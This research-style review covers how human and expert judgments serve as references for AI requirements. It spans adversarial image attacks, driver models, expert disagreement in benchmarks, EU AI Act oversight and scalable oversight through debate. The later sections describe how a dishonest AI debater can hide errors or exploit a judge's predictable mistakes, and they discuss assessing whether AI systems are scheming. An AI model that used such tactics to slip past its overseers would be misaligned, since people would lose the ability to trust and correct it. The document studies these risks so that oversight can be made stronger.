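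A test can easily miss a real fall in human performance. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right but only 90% of the pictures in some interval. A one-sided binomial test would detect that fall only about 38% of the time with 50 answers in the interval, compared with about 99% of the time with 500. A smaller experiment therefore tends to produce a wider tolerated range and a stricter requirement for the classifier. With 100,000 answers, however, even a fall from 95% to 94.8% would probably be significant and could end the range.

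The frost limits suggest that the test for changed answers missed real changes. People's accuracy fell significantly at a visual change of 0.84, but the test found no significant change in their answers until 0.91. When there are only two possible answers, accuracy cannot fall unless some answers change from right to wrong, so people's answers almost certainly did change between those points.

The same reasoning weakens the evidence that the limits can be reused for new photographs from the same source. The researchers re-estimated the human curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that the confidence intervals overlapped with those from the full set. But two curves can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap, and both subsets were drawn from the full set.

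A better rule would start from the largest fall the specification allows, such as two percentage points. The range would extend only as far as the data showed the true fall to be below that limit. Small experiments would then narrow the range rather than widen it, and a trivial difference detected in a very large experiment would not end it.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test follows this rule by requiring positive evidence that a difference is smaller than a stated bound. Fazlija and colleagues use one in SCOOTER, their framework for testing whether altered images look unaltered. Participants rate each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passes if the average rating of its pictures is within 0.2 of the average for unaltered photographs.

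The procedure, known as two one-sided tests, uses one test to rule out a large difference in each direction. One must reject the possibility that unaltered photographs score more than 0.2 higher than altered ones, and the other that they score more than 0.2 lower. The attack passes only if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which means the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

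Suppose the measured gap is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, and the attack passes. In a smaller study with a standard error of 0.15, the interval widens to about −0.20 to 0.30, and the attack fails. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either study, so a researcher relying on it could make any attack look invisible by recruiting too few people.

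The researchers tested six attacks with 346 participants, 50 to 74 per attack. Each participant rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs. The table's first three attacks recolor a photograph, and the other three use an image generator. The last column gives the share of altered pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated as modified.

| Attack | Average, unaltered | Average, altered | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
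|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 | 89% |
| cAdv | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 89% |
| AdvPP | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 29% |
| ACA | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 61% |

None of the six passed. Even the smallest gap is more than five times the bound, which establishes that people can see the changes. Fazlija and colleagues describe the failed tests themselves as statistically significant evidence of this, but a failed equivalence test may only mean that the study was too small. The researchers had chosen a classifier trained to resist small changes, which may have forced the attacks to make more visible ones. AdvPP, the least visible attack, fooled that classifier on only 8% of photographs, while the most visible one fooled it on 92%.

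The unaltered photographs also scored lower in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, apparently because convincing fakes made people doubt real pictures. Evaluators should therefore compare an attack's ratings with ratings of unaltered pictures from the same session, as SCOOTER does.

The bound of 0.2 is less well founded than the test. To choose it, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied. For SemanticAdv it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, within 0.2 of the overall average of 0.92. This range reflects how much groups differ by chance, which depends on their size, but not how large a difference matters to anyone. It also understates the chance variation, because groups of 50 drawn from the same 74 people overlap heavily. Averages from entirely new groups would vary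 nearly twice as much. Someone writing a safety requirement would do better to base the bound on the consequences of a visible change.

### Screening the raters

Careless raters are a particular danger in an equivalence test. Their random answers make a difference harder to find, which works against a researcher who hopes to find one in an ordinary test but can help an attack pass an equivalence test. If attentive raters would produce a gap of 0.3 and 40% of the panel clicks at random, the measured gap shrinks to about 0.18, which is inside the bound.

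SCOOTER therefore screens its raters in several steps. It recruits through Prolific, an online service that lets researchers exclude people who report color blindness or are not fluent in English. Applicants do not see these criteria, so they have less reason to lie. Participants must then get all five images right in a color vision test. Next, they must identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs, which someone guessing would do 11% of the time. The main study also includes six attention checks among its pictures. Three are obviously distorted photographs, and three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. SCOOTER excludes anyone who fails two.

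In the first experiment, 74 of 128 people remained after exclusions and dropouts. The color test removed 17, the practice pairs 16 and the attention checks 5, and another 16 left or had technical problems. Many people who failed the color test had never chosen the option "I don't see a digit", so some were probably inattentive rather than color-blind. When the researchers tried further filters on the first three experiments, average ratings changed little, by at most about 0.04. For the last four experiments, the published counts add up to more people than the researchers invited.

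Excluding people for being fast would be harder to justify, since faster participants tended to do better. Fazlija and colleagues still suggest that future studies exclude anyone who averages 2.5 seconds or less per picture.

Screening also makes raters less like ordinary viewers. SCOOTER's raters have studied examples of edited pictures, passed a test on them and know they are looking for edits, so they are too strict a panel for testing the claim that most people looking casually would miss a change.

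### Cheaper substitutes for the panel

A SCOOTER study costs about £215, including payments to people the checks exclude. Participants who finish get £2.70 for roughly 18 minutes. The original plan for the design, described by Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) in *How Real Is Real?*, was to invite 690 people per attack to rate pictures on a slider from −100 to 100. After the first three experiments, the researchers settled on 50 people because average ratings barely varied between simulated groups of that size.

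Having GPT-4o rate an attack's pictures would cost at most about $4.90. It recognized 96% of the unaltered photographs as real and flagged most pictures from four of the attacks. But it did worst on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest, and gave those pictures an average score of 0.5, on the "real" side of the scale. GPT-4o can serve as a first screen to reject attacks with obvious flaws. Passing that screen is weak evidence, because GPT-4o missed most of the changes made by AdvPP, where careful judgment was most needed. Newer models may do better.

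Automatic formulas did worse. Natural Color Fool got the best score on a widely used measure of image realism, although people found it the easiest to spot. Among 15 formulas that compare an altered picture with its original, even the most consistent rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings. Those ratings concern whether a picture looks edited, while Hu and colleagues asked whether people could still recognize a car, so the result does not refute their visual-change scale.

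### The competent and careful driver

Vehicle regulators also derive requirements from human performance. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It classifies dangerous situations as preventable or unpreventable, depending on whether a simulated "competent and careful" driver would avoid a crash. Systems must avoid crashes in the preventable situations. They are also expected, but not required, to avoid some crashes in the unpreventable ones.

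One of its two simulated drivers follows fixed rules. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 meters from the center of that lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity 0.6 seconds later. At 60 km/h, the driver's car would travel about 19 meters before the brakes came on. The other simulated driver brakes in proportion to the risk and can start earlier.

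*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. Cameras and radar in American volunteers' cars had recorded the near-crashes. The researchers removed each driver's reaction from the recording and let the simulated drivers respond instead. The simulated driver with fixed rules generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. The other braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

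A slow simulated driver makes the requirement easier to meet. Under the fixed rules, the three crashes would count as unpreventable even though real drivers avoided them, so a system that crashed in the same situations would not fail. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulated driver, because the researchers chose near-crashes, so every real driver in the sample had avoided a collision. They also left out distracted drivers and those who steered away instead of braking. The three cases are evidence against calling the simulated driver competent and careful, which is the standard the regulation sets, but they do not establish that it is worse than an average driver.

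In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving. It requires a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). The January draft again used the phrase "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). But Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told a UN session in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument, and monitoring once the cars are on the road (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). This avoids fixing a questionable reaction time in law, but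 leaves more of the decision about what a competent driver would do to the people who review the safety argument.

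## Experts as the reference

Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a car, but few people can tell whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user is safe or whether a research proposal is good. For the harder judgments, researchers replace ordinary raters with specialists, hoping to close the expertise gap, which is the difference between what judges know and what they need to know to judge an item correctly. Whether this works depends on how the researchers identify the specialists.

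The easiest way to choose experts is by credentials, such as a medical license or years of experience. These are quick to check, but people usually earn them on tasks other than the one being studied. Psychiatrists, for example, qualify by treating patients, not by rating chatbots.

Researchers can also check whether a candidate agrees with peers. This catches people who are careless or have misread the instructions. But it penalizes anyone who is right when their colleagues are wrong, and it cannot detect a mistake that a whole profession shares.

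The most direct evidence of an expert's reliability is their accuracy on items with known answers, but measuring it precisely takes many items. Someone who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 69% and 91% on a fifty-item test, so the test cannot reliably distinguish them from someone who is right 90% of the time. Items with known answers may also be easier than the ones that need an expert.

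A person can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. One group of dermatologists had excellent credentials, but their majority vote recognized only 65% of melanomas from photographs.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies by four language models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes practicing with the scales and discussing their differences. They did not know which model had written which reply.

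The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply set out the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would require averaging ratings from 8 psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for the chatbot's limits.

When scoring the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a reply earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

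Jafari and colleagues conclude that more calibration or discussion would not resolve such differences, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. This explanation of why the two disagreed is persuasive, but a specification can avoid this particular dispute by splitting the question. Almost anyone can check whether a reply includes a statement that it comes from an AI. Whether to require that statement is a policy decision, which the people writing the specification can make openly instead of letting it depend on which psychiatrist they hire.

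Some of the statistics are weaker evidence of deep disagreement than they appear. Krippendorff's alpha for the chatbot's limits was −0.203, which the paper interprets as some raters scoring high whenever others scored low. But a constant difference in harshness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rated any reply above another.

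The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies differ little, and they may have differed little on the harm factors. Rater C's average scores on those factors were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5. The paper interprets these scores as showing that Rater C saw the most potential for harm, but it also describes 5 as the best score on every factor. If 5 was the best score, Rater C found nearly all the replies harmless.

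The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more about replies where a mistake could be fatal. Their scores differed from their average by 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. They disagreed just as much about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations as about those on suicide. Because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, the study cannot separate disagreement between psychiatrists from inconsistency in each one's own ratings.

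No answer key existed for these replies, but clinicians have been tested on a related skill, predicting suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions were only marginally better than chance. Psychiatrists can therefore have the right credentials and still agree poorly with each other and predict poorly.

### Checking experts against known answers

Researchers can measure experts' accuracy by hiding items with known answers among the items they label. *DeepFact* (2026), a project on checking the claims in AI-written research reports, did this with PhD-level specialists. Unassisted, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. A benchmark built from their labels would have marked many correct answers wrong.

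The project addresses this by letting the systems under test challenge the reference before anyone scores them. A model that disagrees with a label has to submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Judging a specific objection with evidence attached is apparently easier than researching a claim from scratch.

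However, the systems being tested then influence the labels used to score them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 true-or-false claims and labels 20 of them wrongly, and a model also gets 20 wrong, independently of the benchmark's errors. They will disagree on 32 claims, half of which the model gets wrong, and both will be wrong on another four. Even if the model challenges all 32 labels and the auditor decides every case correctly, nobody will examine the four shared mistakes. The model will score 84%, although its true accuracy is 80%. If the auditor wrongly accepts four of the model's 16 mistaken challenges, its score rises to 88%.

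In practice, the experts' errors and the model's are unlikely to be independent. If the experts consulted the same misleading web page that the model relied on, they will make more of the same mistakes as the model, and fewer of those mistakes will come up for review. Having several different models challenge the labels would help, as would auditing a random sample of unchallenged labels.

Knowing how models performed can also influence an auditor's labels. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark on Mexican regulations, in which AI agents decided whether the supplied text contained enough evidence for the reference answer. The agents could see which models had failed on each question. The authors acknowledge that this may have encouraged the agents to label evidence as absent where models had failed, and that they did not run a blind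 audit to check. A planned review by a former regulator did not take place.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had a physicist who knew the relevant subfield audit each problem. The physicist first decided whether the problem was well posed and the reference solution correct. If both were, the physicist then judged the model's answer and recorded whether the model or the automatic grader had made the error. This order makes it harder to excuse a model's mistake by finding fault with the question, and it works best if the auditor judges the problem before seeing the model's answer.

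### Predicting what researchers prefer

For some expert judgments, nobody can prepare an answer key in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the researchers' preference is the reference.

For *TASTE*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers were assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual work and four for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered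 opinion.

Each label in the benchmark comes from one researcher, called the anchor rater. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the anchor rater reported strong confidence in both judgments after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

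To estimate how well a human expert would do, they used the scores of the two researchers who had scored the same question but had not talked to the anchor rater. For each proposal, they picked one of the two scores at random, then checked whether the anchor rater preferred the proposal with the higher score. The anchor rater did in 77% of the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. Agreement was 83% in pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

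The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree about pairs that one of them found clear-cut, not how often they pick the better research. With 85 pairs, its margin of error is about nine points, and probably more because many pairs share a proposal.

Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers outside a pair agreed with its members' preferences only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and there were just 65 such comparisons after discussion. Confidence was therefore a better indicator than discussion of which preferences other researchers would share.

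The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. About 17% of disagreements arose because someone misread the proposal, and 9% because someone did not know of relevant earlier work. More time could resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, which only experiments could settle. A further 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable, which neither more time nor experiments could resolve.

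In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, all within the range expected from guessing. Newer models did no better. Claude Opus 5, released after Fable 5, scored near chance even though it was among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the gap between models and people comes from how they understood the task. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but it must have matched the researchers on only about four of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

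A model with good research judgment could also get a low score on this test. *TasteVal* (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and scored both by the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Choosing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals, so the two findings do not conflict. But where results are available, they are a better reference than experts' preferences, because a model gets credit for being right when the experts are wrong.

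### Standards that shift

An expert's standard can also change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one.

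The paper does not give the number of scores, and those percentages are consistent with as few as eight scores. The finding is a reason to test experts for consistency, but it is not enough evidence to estimate how much their standards usually shift. No score moved by more than one point, so a rule that requires a two-point gap, like the one in TASTE, would be less sensitive to such changes.

Written criteria may not fully capture the standard that experts apply. Lin and colleagues asked experts to describe their criteria, then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, with and without that description. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, or they may have been rationalizing, since they described their criteria after scoring. The problem may also lie with the method rather than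 the experts, because the model was a small one from 2024 and the researchers tried only one way of editing the criteria into it.

Experts can disagree about individual items and still agree on which system performs better. For *HERA* (2026), a test of an AI agent that measures quantum devices, two experts graded the same 145 items. The researchers had sealed a prediction that the experts would agree on at least 70% of the items, but they agreed on only 64.8%. Both experts still scored every session with the agent's full reference material higher than either of the two sessions with part of it removed. These grades are adequate evidence that the material helped. They would be much weaker support for requiring the agent to reach a particular score, because whether it did could depend on which expert graded it.

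### When acceptance is close to the goal

Maintainers of open-source software projects decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. If the aim is to write changes that a project will accept, the maintainer's decision comes close to defining success. A maintainer's authority also establishes whose judgment counts, whereas a psychiatrist's credentials do not.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a coding benchmark around this decision in *Introducing FrontierCode*. For the harder version in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their grading criteria cover whether the code works and whether it fits the project, for instance by following its conventions. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

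Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. This is an average of partial scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. But if all tasks carry equal weight, at least 45.5% of its solutions must have passed every blocking criterion, because failed solutions count as zero.

Asking experts whether they would accept a change can give a very different result from running automatic tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Unlike human contributors, the AI agents could not revise their work after feedback, so the result probably understates how much of their work could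 be accepted with help.

Employers can apply a similar standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

FrontierCode only approximates a maintainer's decision, because it applies criteria that the maintainer wrote before seeing the solution. An unusual but excellent change might fail the criteria, and a bad one might pass for a reason nobody anticipated.

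Maintainers also accept code with hidden faults. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally made. Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle problems in the originals, though not every difference corrects a mistake. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which the company reported to the project. A maintainer's approval can define whether code fits the project's style, but it is only evidence that the code is secure.

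### What EU law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act relies on competent people to supervise high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

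In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Neither article sets a minimum accuracy for the overseer or requires anyone to measure it. For the machine, however, Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, and the provider has to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second person helps only if the two do not make the same mistakes, and the Act does not require anyone to test whether they do.

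Lawmakers have reasons not to set a single accuracy figure, because overseers do very different jobs and many of their decisions have no known correct answer. But if the law requires "competence" without any measurement, organizations can rely on credentials, and the specialists in *DeepFact* misjudged about two in five claims despite theirs. An organization could do more than the Act requires by occasionally slipping in cases where it knows the system is wrong and counting how many its overseers catch.

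## Oversight methods that rest on human judgments

Planted errors can test an overseer only if somebody knows where the errors are. For some work nobody knows, because it is too long to read or draws on more knowledge than any one person has. A specific objection to such work can still be easy to check. Someone who would never find the bug in a 3,000-line program can run the input that a critic says will crash it. Several oversight methods therefore use AI systems to find the disputed part of the work, so that a person has to judge only that part.

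### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Later experiments mostly follow the same steps:

1. The researcher gives both debaters a question and assigns them opposing answers.
2. Each debater writes an opening argument, often without seeing the other's.
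3. For a fixed number of rounds, each debater reads the transcript so far and attacks the other's case.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. If the debate is part of training, the winner is rewarded.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether someone who takes lisinopril and a diuretic can safely take ibuprofen. One argues that an occasional dose is fine, and the other quotes the leaflet's warning about kidney injury. A judge who knows no pharmacology can still check the quotation. Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, debaters trained to win will learn to tell the truth.

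Consultancy uses a single AI system, the consultant. The researcher assigns it an answer, which is wrong half the time, and it tries to persuade the judge that the answer is correct. The judge asks questions for a fixed number of rounds and then picks an answer. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline because it resembles ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues the other side.

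Consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a win for debate may only mean that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Letting the consultant choose its own answer removes that handicap, but current models usually choose the right answer, so a judge who believed everything would score well without overseeing anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much more the judge believes a system when it argues for the truth, so a judge who believes everything scores zero. If the judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

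"AI Safety via Debate", the 2018 paper that proposed debate as an oversight method, raises two doubts about it. A debate follows one line of argument down to a single point, but many conclusions depend on combining several lines of evidence. Sophisticated arguments may also use concepts that the judge cannot understand.

### Human judgments as a defining oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how few human judgments a debate needs. They model the task as a computation that sometimes consults a human, represented by an oracle, and the correct result is whatever the computation produces with the oracle's answers. One of their examples is a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Most of the plan is routine, but one step excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and someone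 has to judge which flaws are clear. The correct review is the one the plan would produce if people answered every such question.

This treats human judgment as what defines correctness, but only for single steps. Nobody has to be able to judge the finished review.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol is simple. Debater A writes out every step of the work, debater B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A has been honest, every objection fails because no step is wrong. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can point to it. The judge needs the same number of human judgments however many studies the review covers. An honest debater does only slightly more computing than the task requires, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debaters must, however, predict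 accurately how people would answer.

When people's answers vary, debater A has to state the probability of each answer, such as a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in a certain study. If debater B objects, the judge asks raters the question, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that rate.

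This version also needs an assumption about stability, because small errors in many stated probabilities could add up to a large error in the conclusion. A computation is *K-Lipschitz* if replacing the oracle O with any other oracle O′ changes the chance of a "yes" by less than K times the largest change in any single answer:

|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × max |P(O answers yes) − P(O′ answers yes)|

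With K = 1, changing every answer's probability by one percentage point changes the conclusion's probability by less than one point. A conclusion that requires ten "yes" answers is less stable. If the probability of each "yes" drops from 100% to 99%, the conclusion's probability drops from 100% to about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so K is about 10.

The number of human judgments grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the task. A conclusion with K = 10 therefore needs about 100 times as many judgments as one with K = 1. K can be as large as the number of steps. The method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

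The protocol also has a very large fixed overhead. With K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in A's stated probability, and the protocol as printed collects about 20 million ratings of the one disputed question. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem describes how the required work grows, and does not show that the method is practical. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead measures how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, and argues that few are needed even for complex tasks.

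### Errors that nobody can locate

In these protocols, A writes out steps that a person could check one by one. For harder questions, A might instead split a claim into smaller claims, let B choose one to dispute, and repeat the process until a person can judge what is left. If A is dishonest, it can then hide an error where B cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose A falsely claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. B can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but finding a factor may be infeasible for any computer, so B does not know which range to dispute.

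*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which B does not need to find the error in A's argument. B wins immediately by showing that A's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in individual claims. Otherwise, B picks a claim at random, with more important claims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose A argues that most of 99 papers support a theory by claiming that 66 of them do. If most do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so B will pick a false one about a quarter of the time. If A relies on only 50 of the 99 papers, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and B might have to check all 50 to find it.

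The sensitivity score, ρ, is about 4 for the claim about 66 papers and 50 for the claim about 50 papers. A conclusion that requires ten claims to be true scores 10. One run of a debate with d levels catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64 for a score of 4 and 1 in 1,000 for a score of 10, so the debate has to be repeated many times. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol limited to asking people questions and observing their answers can do fundamentally better.

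### Disputed parts and shared errors

The theory takes people's answers as correct. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, objects that this assumption fails for much of the work that most needs oversight. Its example is AI agents that do safety research and assess whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The assessment might include deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new system. Experts can disagree about this even when the question is separated from the rest of the assessment.

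Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol could record such a dispute as a probability of 50%, which would accurately describe expert opinion. But whether the new system is scheming does not depend on what experts believe.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that errors in different pieces of research may be correlated. For example, an AI agent might write ten papers, each with evidence that the new system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong.

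Shared errors can make a conclusion more or less reliable, depending on how it uses the evidence. For example, a conclusion might rest on ten judgments, each right 95% of the time. In the table's middle row, a common assumption has a 2.5% chance of failing and making all ten wrong, and the judgments' remaining errors are independent.

| Errors | All ten right | Fewer than six right |
|---|---|---|
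| Independent | 60% | 0.006% |
| Half shared | 75% | 2.5% |
| Entirely shared | 95% | 5% |

If a conclusion needs all ten judgments to be right, independent errors are worse than shared ones, because each judgment is a separate chance to go wrong. When each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If any six right judgments are enough, shared errors are worse, and someone who wrongly treated the ten papers as independent would then underestimate the risk of a false conclusion by a factor of nearly 800. Debate suits arguments in which every step must hold, since finding one bad step is enough to refute them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no current method deals satisfactorily with correlated evidence, where each paper may be sound and the mistake lies in how somebody combined them.

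They reply to the problem of disputed parts by arguing that splitting up a task still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. How often that is true in safety research is, in their view, an open question. Easier parts may also not be enough. Suppose a person who judged the whole work directly would be right 70% of the time. If the work is split into ten parts and the person is right 95% of the time on each, every part is much easier to judge than the whole, but the chance of getting all ten right is only about 60%. To match the direct judgment, the person would have to be right about 96.5% of the time on each part.

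Debate reduces this problem because the judge rules on only one part. If the work contains an error and an honest critic finds it, the judge will rule correctly 95% of the time. But if the work is correct, a dishonest critic chooses which part the judge sees, and a critic who can predict the judge's mistakes will choose a part the judge would wrongly reject. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten parts can be exploited this way. Correct work would then survive only 60% of the time, the same as if the judge had checked every part. Debate therefore needs judges whose mistakes are both rare and hard to predict.

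Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, developed a theory in which the human checker can err. In their model, each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. They cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Small parts of an argument are evidently not always easy to judge, perhaps because a step is hard to assess without its context.

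### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need questions that they can score but the judges cannot answer alone. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to get such questions, known as sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which an AI model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use the model, together with the oversight method, to produce the best answers they can without expert help. Afterwards, the researcher scores their answers against the experts' answers.

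Lay people could judge debates between chatbots about drug interactions, with pharmacists supplying the reference answers. For the method to succeed, the lay people would have to do better than they do unaided and better than a chatbot does alone. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who questioned a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone.

In many experiments, the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, and having read it stands in for expertise. These experiments cost little to run and give clear answers, but a quotation can give the judge a missing fact much more easily than a missing skill.

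### What happened when people judged debates

Most of the early experiments used stories that the judges could not read. Short debates between people, tested in 2022, did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, used longer debates and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the experts were human, but not when they were GPT-4. Many errors in the human consultancies occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

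In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped weaker judges. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas stronger consultants made them less accurate because judges agreed with the consultants more often. The advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the story themselves, so part of the benefit came from retrieving evidence. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic, mostly in tasks where the judges had the same information as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

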